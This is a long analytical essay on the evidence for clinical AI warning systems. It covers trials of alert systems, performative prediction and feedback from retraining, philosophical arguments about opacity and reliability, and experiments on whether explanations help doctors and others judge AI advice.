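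Nobody had foreseen this, and nobody has fully explained it. Wilson wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or been distracted, but told Medical Xpress, in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), that there was no single clear cause. The difference was confined to two of the six hospitals, so it could be partly due to chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* notes that the researchers took it for a true effect. That review pooled the available studies and concluded that the alerts probably don't cut deaths by as much as a tenth, and that they are associated with more dialysis. So a correct warning, produced by a rule that any doctor could check, may still have led to deaths, and this came to light only because there was a comparison group.

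Other warning systems have done better. CONCERN estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from patterns in what nurses record. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, its researchers randomly assigned hospital units to use it or not. UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes a significant reduction in hospital deaths in the trial.

Much of the evidence that hospitals rely on is weaker than this. A July 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a ward warning score, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent after the hospitals adopted the index, as NJBIZ reported in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. That is a 24 per cent reduction in the odds of death, but the researchers estimated an 18 per cent reduction after adjusting for patients' risk. Measured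 differences between the earlier and later patients therefore seem to explain part of the fall. Unmeasured differences, or other improvements in the same period, might explain more.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and can take years, during which patients and treatments change and the model may go out of date. Where a trial is impractical, they favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each specified treatment, an approach they call prediction under intervention. On the ward, such a model would show the doctor one risk if she treats and another if she waits. She needs that comparison, but it is much harder to estimate. Without data from randomised trials, researchers have to assume that the records include every important reason doctors had for treating one patient and not another.

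### What happens when the hospital retrains the model

In the example of the two groups, the forecast for group two was too high after the launch. The usual response to such a mismatch is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model forecasts 20 per cent survival for group two. Doctors still withhold treatment, so 20 per cent survive and the forecast is exactly right. The model has a high AUC and perfect calibration, but 20 people in every 100 die who would have lived with treatment.

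In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues built a general theory of this situation. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead prevent the jam it predicts, because drivers avoid that road. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That is too broad, since predictions about patients in a silent run influence nothing until somebody sees them.

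In ordinary machine learning, the data stay fixed and the developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model, because acting on a model's predictions can change the distribution of people and outcomes. They call a model stable if it has the smallest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. They call a model optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

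One of their toy examples, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. Suppose the true chance of default for one type of borrower is 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50 per cent. If the bank forecasts 70 per cent, 74 per cent default. The bank retrains, forecasts 74, and gets 74.8. Repeated retraining settles at 75 per cent, where forecast and outcome agree. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83 per cent. It is nearly 7 points too high, but it pushes more borrowers into default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. A developer who looked for the model that was most accurate once deployed could therefore favour one that does more harm.

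In group two also, even the model with the smallest prediction error leads doctors to withhold treatment, because outcomes are easier to predict when 80 per cent of patients die than when 60 per cent do. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the error at a stable point can exceed the smallest achievable error by an arbitrarily large amount. That result concerns only prediction error, and neither stability nor the smallest error is necessarily related to how many people survive.

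*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use never contradict its predictions. It also gives a simple test for stability, which involves collecting current data, fitting the best model to them, and checking whether the model in use does as well. The harmful model passes this test. To detect the harm, the hospital needs results from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. If doctors treated a random 50 of 100 patients in group two, they could expect about 20 survivors among those treated and 10 among the rest.

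### Drift, feedback and shared errors

Some consequences remain invisible however carefully a doctor examines each case. Drift, a change over time in the patients, their treatment or the model, makes past performance a poor guide. If healthier patients begin to arrive, the first imaginary ward can turn into the second. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that excludes some patients from ECMO, a technique that oxygenates the blood outside the body, because such patients rarely survived in the past. If the technique improves, a model that never changes will keep excluding people whom ECMO could now save. Staff may also lose the habit of judging patients without the alert.

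Regular local checks expose this kind of change if they cover the base rate and the treatments in use as well as the model's accuracy. Finding the cause is harder because the alert itself also alters outcomes. Running a silent copy of the model in wards that don't use the alert can help. If the copy gets worse there too, something other than the alert has changed. Vendor updates are a separate problem, because a trial of one version is only indirect evidence about the next, and Balcarcel and colleagues found little established guidance on how to update models safely.

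Feedback begins when the results of earlier advice become training data. In Balcarcel and colleagues' illustration, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10 per cent, so the patient goes without it and dies. After five years of such decisions, the retrained model puts the chance at zero. Some of these patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* stresses that this makes learning harder, because the records can look the same whether or not the decision caused the death.

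Feedback can also make a good alert stop working. On the first ward, 7.4 per cent of flagged patients deteriorated once doctors treated them early, well below the treatment threshold of 20 per cent. A model retrained on these figures would rate similar patients as low-risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Doctors would stop treating them, the share who deteriorate would return to 29.6 per cent, and the next round of retraining would bring the warnings back. The model might alternate indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in outcomes. A strict threshold breaks that condition, since moving one forecast from 21 to 19 per cent can leave a patient untreated.

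To detect feedback, a hospital has to store each outcome with the alert and the treatment that followed it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or separating out decisions made without access to predictions. Both methods leave less data to learn from. A hospital could also withhold alerts in a small, random share of cases, but that will be hard to justify once it believes the alerts save lives.

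When many institutions use the same model, one is less likely to catch another's errors. Suppose two hospitals have different alerts, each of which misses 20 per cent of ill patients, and the misses are independent. An ill patient whom the first hospital sends to the second has a 4 per cent chance of being missed by both. If the hospitals use the same model on the same data, the chance is 20 per cent, because the second alert misses the same patients as the first. A borrower whom one bank rejects can normally try another, but that is little help if every bank buys its scores from one supplier.

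Shared use also removes the evidence that would reveal the error. As long as some hospitals still treat patients in group two, researchers can compare the survival of treated and untreated patients. Once every hospital follows the same forecast, that comparison is no longer possible, and 20 per cent survival looks like a fact about the disease. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the related point that such predictions influence outcomes more pervasively as their use widens. There is little direct evidence on how often hospitals share errors in this way. Regulators or researchers could gather it by running different institutions' models on the same cases and counting how often they fail together. If hospitals adopted a new model in random order, the late adopters would also provide a comparison group until they began using it.

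### When nobody can supply the probabilities

A large enough trial could in principle measure the effect of treating group two. For some choices, though, no study would give the decision-maker the number she needs. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, discusses decisions that are hard to reverse and that may change the person who makes them. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people can't evaluate some experiences in advance, because they can learn what the experience is like only by having it and because it may change what they value. Ji calls this radical uncertainty.

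A patient might have to decide whether to accept a treatment that could leave her dependent on a ventilator at home. A model could estimate her chance of surviving, and perhaps of leaving hospital within a month, but not how good life on a ventilator would seem to her once she was living it. Ji worries that a precise score makes the whole decision look like an ordinary risk. Adding a margin of error doesn't solve this, because the margin applies to the probability of survival, not to the value of surviving in that condition.

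He also describes a student who chooses computer science when AI seems to make the degree especially valuable. AI then automates the simpler programming tasks and increases competition for junior jobs. If many students received the same advice, their decisions would add to the competition. In that respect the student's problem resembles performative prediction, but the job market could also change in ways nobody had thought to include in a forecast.

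Ji proposes designing systems to show what they can't predict and which values their recommendations assume. He also proposes that institutions keep alternatives visible before people commit, and help them return to options they gave up. He supports these measures with philosophical argument and examples, but has not tested them. Human advisers face the same uncertainty, and a sound estimate of survival is still worth having. His proposals suggest a randomised trial comparing how many alternatives people consider with and without the advice, and whether they notice what the forecast leaves out. Researchers could also interview former patients repeatedly over several years to learn whether their view of life on a ventilator changed after they started using one. If it often did, doctors would have a reason to offer a trial period of treatment with an agreed review date, provided that stopping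 remained a real option.

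## Must the user understand how the system reasons, or only how reliable it is?

A well-run trial shows how an alert affects patients even if nobody understands how the alert works. Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence is enough for a doctor to use the alert. Holm (2023) names the two main positions. The Validation View holds that a doctor may rely on an opaque system that meets established standards for safety and reliability. The Explanation View, which Holm defends, holds that the doctor must have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output.

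The two sides often argue about different things. A doctor needs to foresee what will happen if she follows the alert, and she may also owe her patient reasons for what she does. Even if she can foresee the outcome without an explanation of how the system reasons, her patient could still be entitled to one.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody knows the mechanism, so they shouldn't demand more of an opaque diagnostic system. He added that choosing a system doctors can understand over a more accurate one can harm patients, because some illnesses go undiagnosed and some people undergo unnecessary tests.

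To see how large this harm could be, suppose the hospital in the first imaginary ward replaces its alert with a readable one that catches 70 per cent of ill patients instead of 80, with the same rate of false alarms. Five more ill patients go untreated, and the net benefit of following the alerts falls from 65 to 45. But hospitals don't always have to choose between accuracy and readability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The Toronto developers gave up little accuracy when they chose a simpler model.

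The comparison with medicines is also weaker than it seems. Doctors can trust a drug with an unknown mechanism because randomised trials have measured its effects on patients. Tests of a prediction model usually measure how often its forecasts come true, and the pneumonia and radiotherapy examples showed that accurate forecasts can still lead to harmful decisions. London's argument is therefore stronger for a system like CONCERN, which researchers tested in a randomised trial, than for one that only has a high AUC. Unlike a pill, which contains the same ingredients in every hospital, an alert performs differently from ward to ward and may change with the next update.

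In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain in more detail what reliability involves. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them, whether or not she can follow that process. They imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because they have evidence that dose-AI is reliable. This evidence can come from comparing results with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that results don't depend on quirks of the model, from the system's record in use, and from expert judgement. Experts can rule out a system even if it does well on a technical test, as in Buijsman's example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces.

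Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't replace reliability. If a second program explains the ward alert, the doctor needs grounds for believing that program, whose workings she can't follow either. This is a good argument against add-on explanations, but it doesn't apply to models that people can read directly, such as the one in which Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

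Under their formal definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that was lucky the first time, but the definition doesn't specify how reliable a system must be for a doctor to act on its results. Alerts on the second imaginary ward are right 7.5 per cent of the time, far more often than randomly chosen warnings would be, but the doctor still shouldn't treat patients on that basis.

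Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief in a result does not settle what to do about it. They describe software that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can trust the software completely and still disagree, because they set different thresholds for treatment.

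### Trusting an expert

People who leave home before a hurricane rarely understand the reasoning behind the forecast. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, uses cases like this to argue that laypeople act reasonably and ethically when they defer to experts whose reasoning they could follow only after years of training. On Ross's view, people want transparency mainly because it indicates that a process is trustworthy, so if they can establish in some other way that an opaque system is trustworthy, they may defer to it as they would to an expert.

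A layperson can't check the forecaster's reasoning, but other forecasters can, and their criticism is part of what makes his forecasts trustworthy. With a system that is opaque to everyone, specialists can check only the results. Ferreira defends reliance on such systems in *Inscrutable processes*, but he points out that an inscrutable algorithm doesn't allow the discussion of reasons that people can, at least in principle, have with an expert.

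The ward doctor also differs from the layperson in having evidence of her own. A layperson who knows nothing about storms has nothing to add to the forecast and can simply accept it, but the doctor has examined the patient and must combine her findings with the alert. To do that, she needs some idea of what information the alert is already based on. The analogy better fits a new care assistant, who can only respond to an alert by calling for help.

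*Critical Engagement*, a paper on transparency in healthcare, defends explanations on similar grounds. If doctors could assess a system's reasons as they assess a colleague's, they could correct their own judgements and make better decisions. This is a claim about outcomes, so experiments can test whether software's explanations have this effect.

### Are human deciders any clearer?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a standard that human deciders don't meet. People often act on hunches and invent reasons afterwards. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment often cited to support this view. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the picture they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice and sincerely gave reasons for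 a choice they hadn't made. The argument is that if people accept such explanations from each other, they should accept equally approximate ones from software. A post on Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, also notes that human minds are often opaque to each other, and treats opacity as a practical matter of weighing the benefit of an output against the effort of following the steps behind it.

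Peters replies that giving a reason can change how a person behaves afterwards. Suppose a doctor tells a colleague that she is treating a patient because of his fast pulse. If the next patient has the same pulse and she waits, the colleague may ask why, so she has an incentive to act consistently with her explanation. Her stated reason can therefore help predict what she will do, even if it was partly invented. When one program explains the output of another, the explanation has no such effect on the underlying system. Peters claims only that people's tendency to act on their stated reasons makes human decisions more transparent in some cases. The face experiment is a weak test of his claim because the participants made a quick choice that they would never have to repeat or defend to colleagues.

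To foresee outcomes, a hospital can compare how often its doctors and its alert are right about the same patients, without understanding how either reasons. One remaining reason to demand stronger evidence from software is that a model's mistakes can recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect her own patients. This is a reason for more testing, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone needs an explanation.

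### Does the doctor know that the output is correct?

Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose. Many philosophers still deny that she knows this before the draw, because her ticket could easily have been the winner. They conclude that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply this idea to a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

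- A doctor knows that an output is correct only if, from her perspective, her belief in it could not easily have been false.
- AI systems sometimes malfunction. A doctor who can neither see how the system works nor check its output can't tell whether this has happened.
- When the stakes are high, her belief could therefore easily be false, even if she has good evidence that the system is generally reliable.
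- So she doesn't know that the output is correct, and if it is, she was lucky.

Some philosophers think opaque systems can produce knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) defends this view for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins without revealing the principles behind its success. The paper relies on a theory in which scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual. On a similar view, a hospital might know that a group of patients is at risk even if no doctor on the ward does. That wouldn't much help a doctor who has to decide about one patient and has only the message on her phone.

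Doctors may act on probabilities, not only on what they know, so even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about knowledge, it doesn't follow that the doctor should ignore the output. An alert on the first imaginary ward means a 29.6 per cent probability of illness. At that probability, treating has the better expected result, even though the doctor doesn't know, and needn't even believe, that the patient is ill.

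Their argument is more useful as a warning about the probability itself. Suppose one in ten alerts on this ward comes from a data error, such as a temperature of 700 °C, and is unrelated to the patient's condition. Only 5 per cent of these patients are ill, which is the base rate, so treating them does harm on average. If the doctor could recognise and ignore the faulty alerts, her average gain per alert would rise from 0.48 to 0.56, in the units of B and H used earlier. To do this, she would need to see the wrong input but not to understand how the model uses it.

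### Letting something else do part of the thinking

A child may stay away from a hot stove because she understands that it burns, which Ferreira calls knowing conformity, or only because her parents told her not to touch it, which he calls mere conformity. She avoids a burn either way. Ferreira argues that society depends on mere conformity through a division of deliberative labour, in which some people do the reasoning and others act on the result. For instance, a court that lacks expertise on an issue sometimes adopts another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning. People achieve more this way than they could alone, and Ferreira thinks an opaque algorithm can do part of the reasoning.

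He holds that people can judge an inscrutable process only by its outcomes, but his argument depends heavily on the assumption that the guidance works. A child who merely obeys may still burn herself on an iron that her parents forgot to mention. A nurse on the ward can measure vital signs every four hours without knowing what triggered the alert. But someone has to notice if the protocol stops helping patients, and that is hard for a person who knows only what to do.

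Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, is more worried about what the person deciding loses. In her example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal they can't see, using only a software estimate of the probability that it is a dog. The software has a high reported success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. A wolf on grass might therefore pass for a dog. Babushkina argues that responsible people have to evaluate their reasons before they act, including their reasons for believing the software. She thinks the debate has focused too much on who is to blame afterwards and too little on the decision itself, when the person can still prevent the harm.

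As a defender of reliability can point out, testing the software on photographs of wolves without snow would expose the fault without anyone looking inside it, but somebody has to think of that test. Anyone who learned that the software relied on snow would think of it immediately, just as Caruana and colleagues thought to ask how hospitals treat asthma because they could read their model. Explanations are therefore most useful for foresight to developers and hospitals, who have time to investigate, whereas a doctor with minutes to decide can't run a new test.

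### What does the affected person deserve?

Suppose every application for a government job goes through GOV-1, an imaginary program that selects better candidates than any human team or rival software. Applicants trust it and can ask for a human review, but nobody can tell them how it weighs the information they provide. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that this opacity harms applicants even though the program is accurate and fair. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme, so she can't plan her life around her own goals. A secretive human committee would harm her in the same way, so Vaassen's argument doesn't hold software to a stricter standard than people.

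The student needs to know which changes to her application would reliably change the result, not how the program works internally. Researchers can often find these changes by varying the inputs and recording the outputs. A list of the connections active inside the network would be accurate but useless to her. She also needs several options, because a change that is easy for one applicant, such as moving house, may be impossible for another.

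Disclosure has drawbacks too, as Vaassen acknowledges. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many will join just to get the job, and membership will no longer indicate much skill. Wealthier applicants may find it easier to meet the published criteria. And if a system may use only reasons that outsiders can follow, it may have to ignore good evidence.

His argument has less force for hospital patients, because a patient can't usefully plan her blood results to get the treatment she wants. Her autonomy depends more on whether she can choose between treatments. Durán and Jongsma argue that a system that offers only one treatment threatens this choice, and that the problem is then the lack of options rather than opacity.

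The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl hold that people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration. If so, even a correct decision can wrong someone. For example, a welfare officer who rejects a claim because of a low score, without reading the claimant's letter about her illness, hasn't considered her case, even if the letter would not have changed the result. Buijsman quotes a similar view from Meyerson and Mackenzie, who think that procedural justice gives people a right to be heard even when hearing them isn't necessary to reach the right result.

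The officer can still read the letter, but the system's opacity makes it harder to weigh, because he can't tell whether the score already reflects the illness. A defender of reliability could add that claimants also have a strong interest in getting the right decision. If careful human consideration leads to more wrongful rejections, many claimants might prefer the software. A trial can measure the increase, but it can't determine how large an increase is acceptable in return for a hearing.

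In medicine, doctors are usually expected to explain their decisions to patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that physicians can't care for patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy unless they can explain their diagnoses and treatment recommendations. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* adds that a responsible doctor should be able to trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a doctor who can't tell whether an output involves bias or relevant uncertainty will struggle to give patients the explanation that shared decision-making requires.

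Durán and Jongsma reply that a doctor has to explain the proposed treatments and what they imply for the patient, but can do so without explaining the algorithm. Doctors already use MRI scanners whose inner workings they don't fully understand. The reply works if the patient wants to know what a treatment is likely to do. It works less well if the patient wants to know why the doctor thinks she is ill, because a scanner produces an image that a specialist can discuss with her, while the ward alert gives only a risk group.

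### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman takes a position between the Validation View and the Explanation View. He agrees that outcomes matter, but argues that an accurate system does not guarantee good ones, because people often follow its advice too much or too little. Explanations also help correct mistakes, since a person has to know the reasoning behind a decision to challenge it. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases helps people object to the system as a whole, but not to a particular decision about them. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system improves outcomes despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to avoid it.

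He thinks that current methods can't properly explain the most complex systems, so a strict demand for explanations would exclude them from high-stakes decisions. He proposes instead that people must be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the system. The system's output should therefore not be the decision itself or something close to it, because the human would then have little to do except check the output.

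Buijsman gives three examples of suitable roles:

- One system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the software.
- In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each mammogram independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either found a possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. The arrangement detected more cancers and saved a good deal of work.
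- A health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses all the others without any AI assistance, so every person whose claim fails can get an explanation from the human who rejected it.

The insurance arrangement works because people rarely demand reasons for an approval. But on a ward, treatment has side effects and waiting can be fatal, so either option can cause harm. The other two examples also leave some choices unexplained. If only the software flags a woman's mammogram, her doctor can explain the results of the further tests, but not why she had to have them. And if the sepsis system fails to suggest an important test, the doctor may clearly explain a wrong diagnosis. Buijsman's proposal assumes that clinicians keep enough skill to notice such omissions.

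### Both questions on the ward

An explanation of the score helps the doctor foresee the result of following the alert only if it helps her compare treating with waiting. It can do this by revealing a faulty temperature reading, for example, or by showing that the software has already considered the patient's appetite. The hospital can often provide the same information through automatic checks of the inputs and counts of past cases. The defenders of reliability are therefore mostly right about foresight, as long as the evidence includes the effects of acting on the alert and someone with time and access keeps looking for hidden faults.

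Accuracy matters less in deciding what the patient is owed. At a minimum, she has a good claim to know that software prompted the doctor's visit, how often such alerts are right, and what her alternatives are. The doctor can tell her, even without knowing what raised the score, that about three in ten patients with this alert will deteriorate without early treatment. That is a legitimate reason for treatment, just as age can be a reason for a screening test. But it tells the patient less about her own condition than a blood result would, and gives her little she could dispute.

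A hospital that followed Buijsman's proposal could use the alert to order a blood test and let the result determine the treatment. On the second imaginary ward, a test that isn't too burdensome is the best option anyway. On the first, if the test is burdensome enough, waiting for a result the doctor can explain leaves patients worse off on average than treating them at once. The hospital could ask patients on admission whether they would rather wait for such a result or be treated at once. None of this would help a patient who deteriorates without triggering an alert, because the doctor may have made no decision about that patient to explain.

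## Which explanations and displays help users judge advice?

Researchers have repeatedly tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. They have also tested simpler additions, such as a probability or a short list of possible answers, as well as delaying or withholding the advice.

### What the main displays contain

Most explanations of a complex model come from a second program that analyses the model. A feature attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. LIME makes many small changes to the patient's data, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the difference between the average prediction and this patient's prediction among the inputs. An image heat map applies the same idea to regions of a picture. One version, occlusion sensitivity, covers one patch at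 a time and colours the patches that change the output most when covered.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Other displays show similar past cases and their outcomes, or a confidence score, which is the software's estimated probability that its answer is right.

A prediction set is a list of possible answers with a guaranteed maximum error rate. Developers usually build it with conformal prediction, which needs past cases with known answers. The model scores every possible answer in each past case. For an error rate of 10 per cent, the developer finds the cut-off score that 90 per cent of the correct answers reached, with a small correction for the number of past cases. For a new case, the software lists every answer that reaches the cut-off. If new cases come from the same population as the past ones, the list will contain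 the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

The table shows invented examples for a patient with a 30 per cent risk on the first imaginary ward. In the heat map example, the alert also uses chest X-rays.

| Display | What the doctor might see | What it tells her about treating or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average risk 5%; fast breathing +12, white-cell count +9, age +5, ate lunch −1; total 30% | Which of her own findings the score already includes |
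| Heat map | An X-ray with the lower left lung in red | Where to look for a problem |
| Counterfactual | With 18 breaths a minute instead of 26, the patient would be in the medium-risk group | How close the patient is to the cut-off |
| Similar past cases | Of 12 similar patients treated early, 2 deteriorated; of 8 not treated early, 4 did | A rough comparison of the two options |
| Confidence score | 30% | Whether the risk is above her treatment threshold |
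| Prediction set | Infection, heart failure or a blood clot in the lung | Which causes to test for |

Several of these are easy to misread. The counterfactual describes the software's output, not the patient's health, so a sedative could slow her breathing and move her into the medium-risk group while making her sicker. The similar cases suggest that early treatment cuts deterioration from 50 to 17 per cent, but if doctors gave early treatment mainly to fitter patients, the comparison misleads much as the asthma records did.

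The guarantee on a prediction set is an average over all patients. On the first ward, where 5 per cent of patients are ill, software that listed only "will stay well" for every patient would be right 95 per cent of the time. It would meet a 90 per cent guarantee and miss all 50 ill patients, so a hospital should ask for a separate guarantee for the ill. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible. A doctor who sees "infection or clot" can't tell whether the software rates them about equally or rates one much higher, and these cases may call for different treatment.

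### The earlier experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. In the first, participants who had a model saw the same predictions for New York apartments, whether it used two inputs or eight. Half of them also saw the weight of each input, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing what their model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden, although following it would have made them more accurate.

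The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than the others, even though their screens showed the weight that caused it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overwhelmed them. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference almost disappeared. A hospital could easily add a similar note, such as a warning that a patient's temperature reading is outside the possible range.

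Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations improve people's accuracy more than a confidence score alone. About 100 people in each group judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The software was roughly as accurate as people working alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the software 84 per cent. People who saw the software's answer and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer were right 88 per cent of the time.

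No type of explanation, even one written by a human expert, made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone did on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the software's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. People's opinions of the software's help were a poor guide to their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw one form of expert explanation rated the help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence score, yet they were no more accurate.

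*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy without a model's help was 73.0 per cent. An ordinary model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone and by 4.4 points when shown with a heat map on the chest X-ray. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them.

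The heat maps visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 2.3-point gain with heat maps could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to undo the damage done by the biased AI.

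Heat maps did little to improve doctors' accuracy in one study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the software's predictions and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also reports that 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above two attribution methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction, though these ratings don't show whether the software deserved their trust.

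More encouraging results sometimes come from easier tests. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a display that made people accept all advice would look as good as one that helped them judge it.

### Newer results

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people both right and wrong advice and scored the two cases separately. In their first experiment, 27 people had to pick the missing picture in a pattern. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the software's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer hardly changed their confidence, but adding the explanation raised it without making them more accurate.

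A second experiment used similar puzzles with 100 people in five groups. The researchers chose puzzles on which the software was right six times out of ten. People were right 24.6 per cent of the time without help and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it. They did about as well with the software's answer alone as with the answer plus a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. People shown written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the software's errors and people shown probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent, but each group had only 20 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

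The third experiment used LSAT questions and had a different result. The software was again right 60 per cent of the time, and each group again had 20 people.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
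| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only people with the language model's explanations did better than the software alone, and they still missed more than half of its errors. This result doesn't show whether the explanations describe how the model reached its answers. The gain is large but needs to be replicated with more people. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, which suggests that one was miscopied. The LSAT explanations also came from a newer language model than the puzzle explanations did, so better writing may account for some of the difference between the tasks.

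An explanation can also help a person reject wrong advice in one way and make them more likely to accept it in another. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people did a price-estimation task and some of them saw feature attributions. People who found the software more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also thought the software more competent and more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the beliefs, so the evidence that the beliefs caused the errors is weaker. If they did, a hospital might benefit more from attributions if it made clear that the doctor remains responsible.

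### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) offer one reason for these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer with less effort than working it out herself. Suppose a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself or trust the program. If the program draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer wrong, because another path might work.

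They classify 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed this kind of check, and in all five people with software did better than either did alone. In 21 it did not, and people with software never did better than both did alone. In the remaining three, people with software did better than either did alone, but they also did so when they saw only recommendations and confidence scores.

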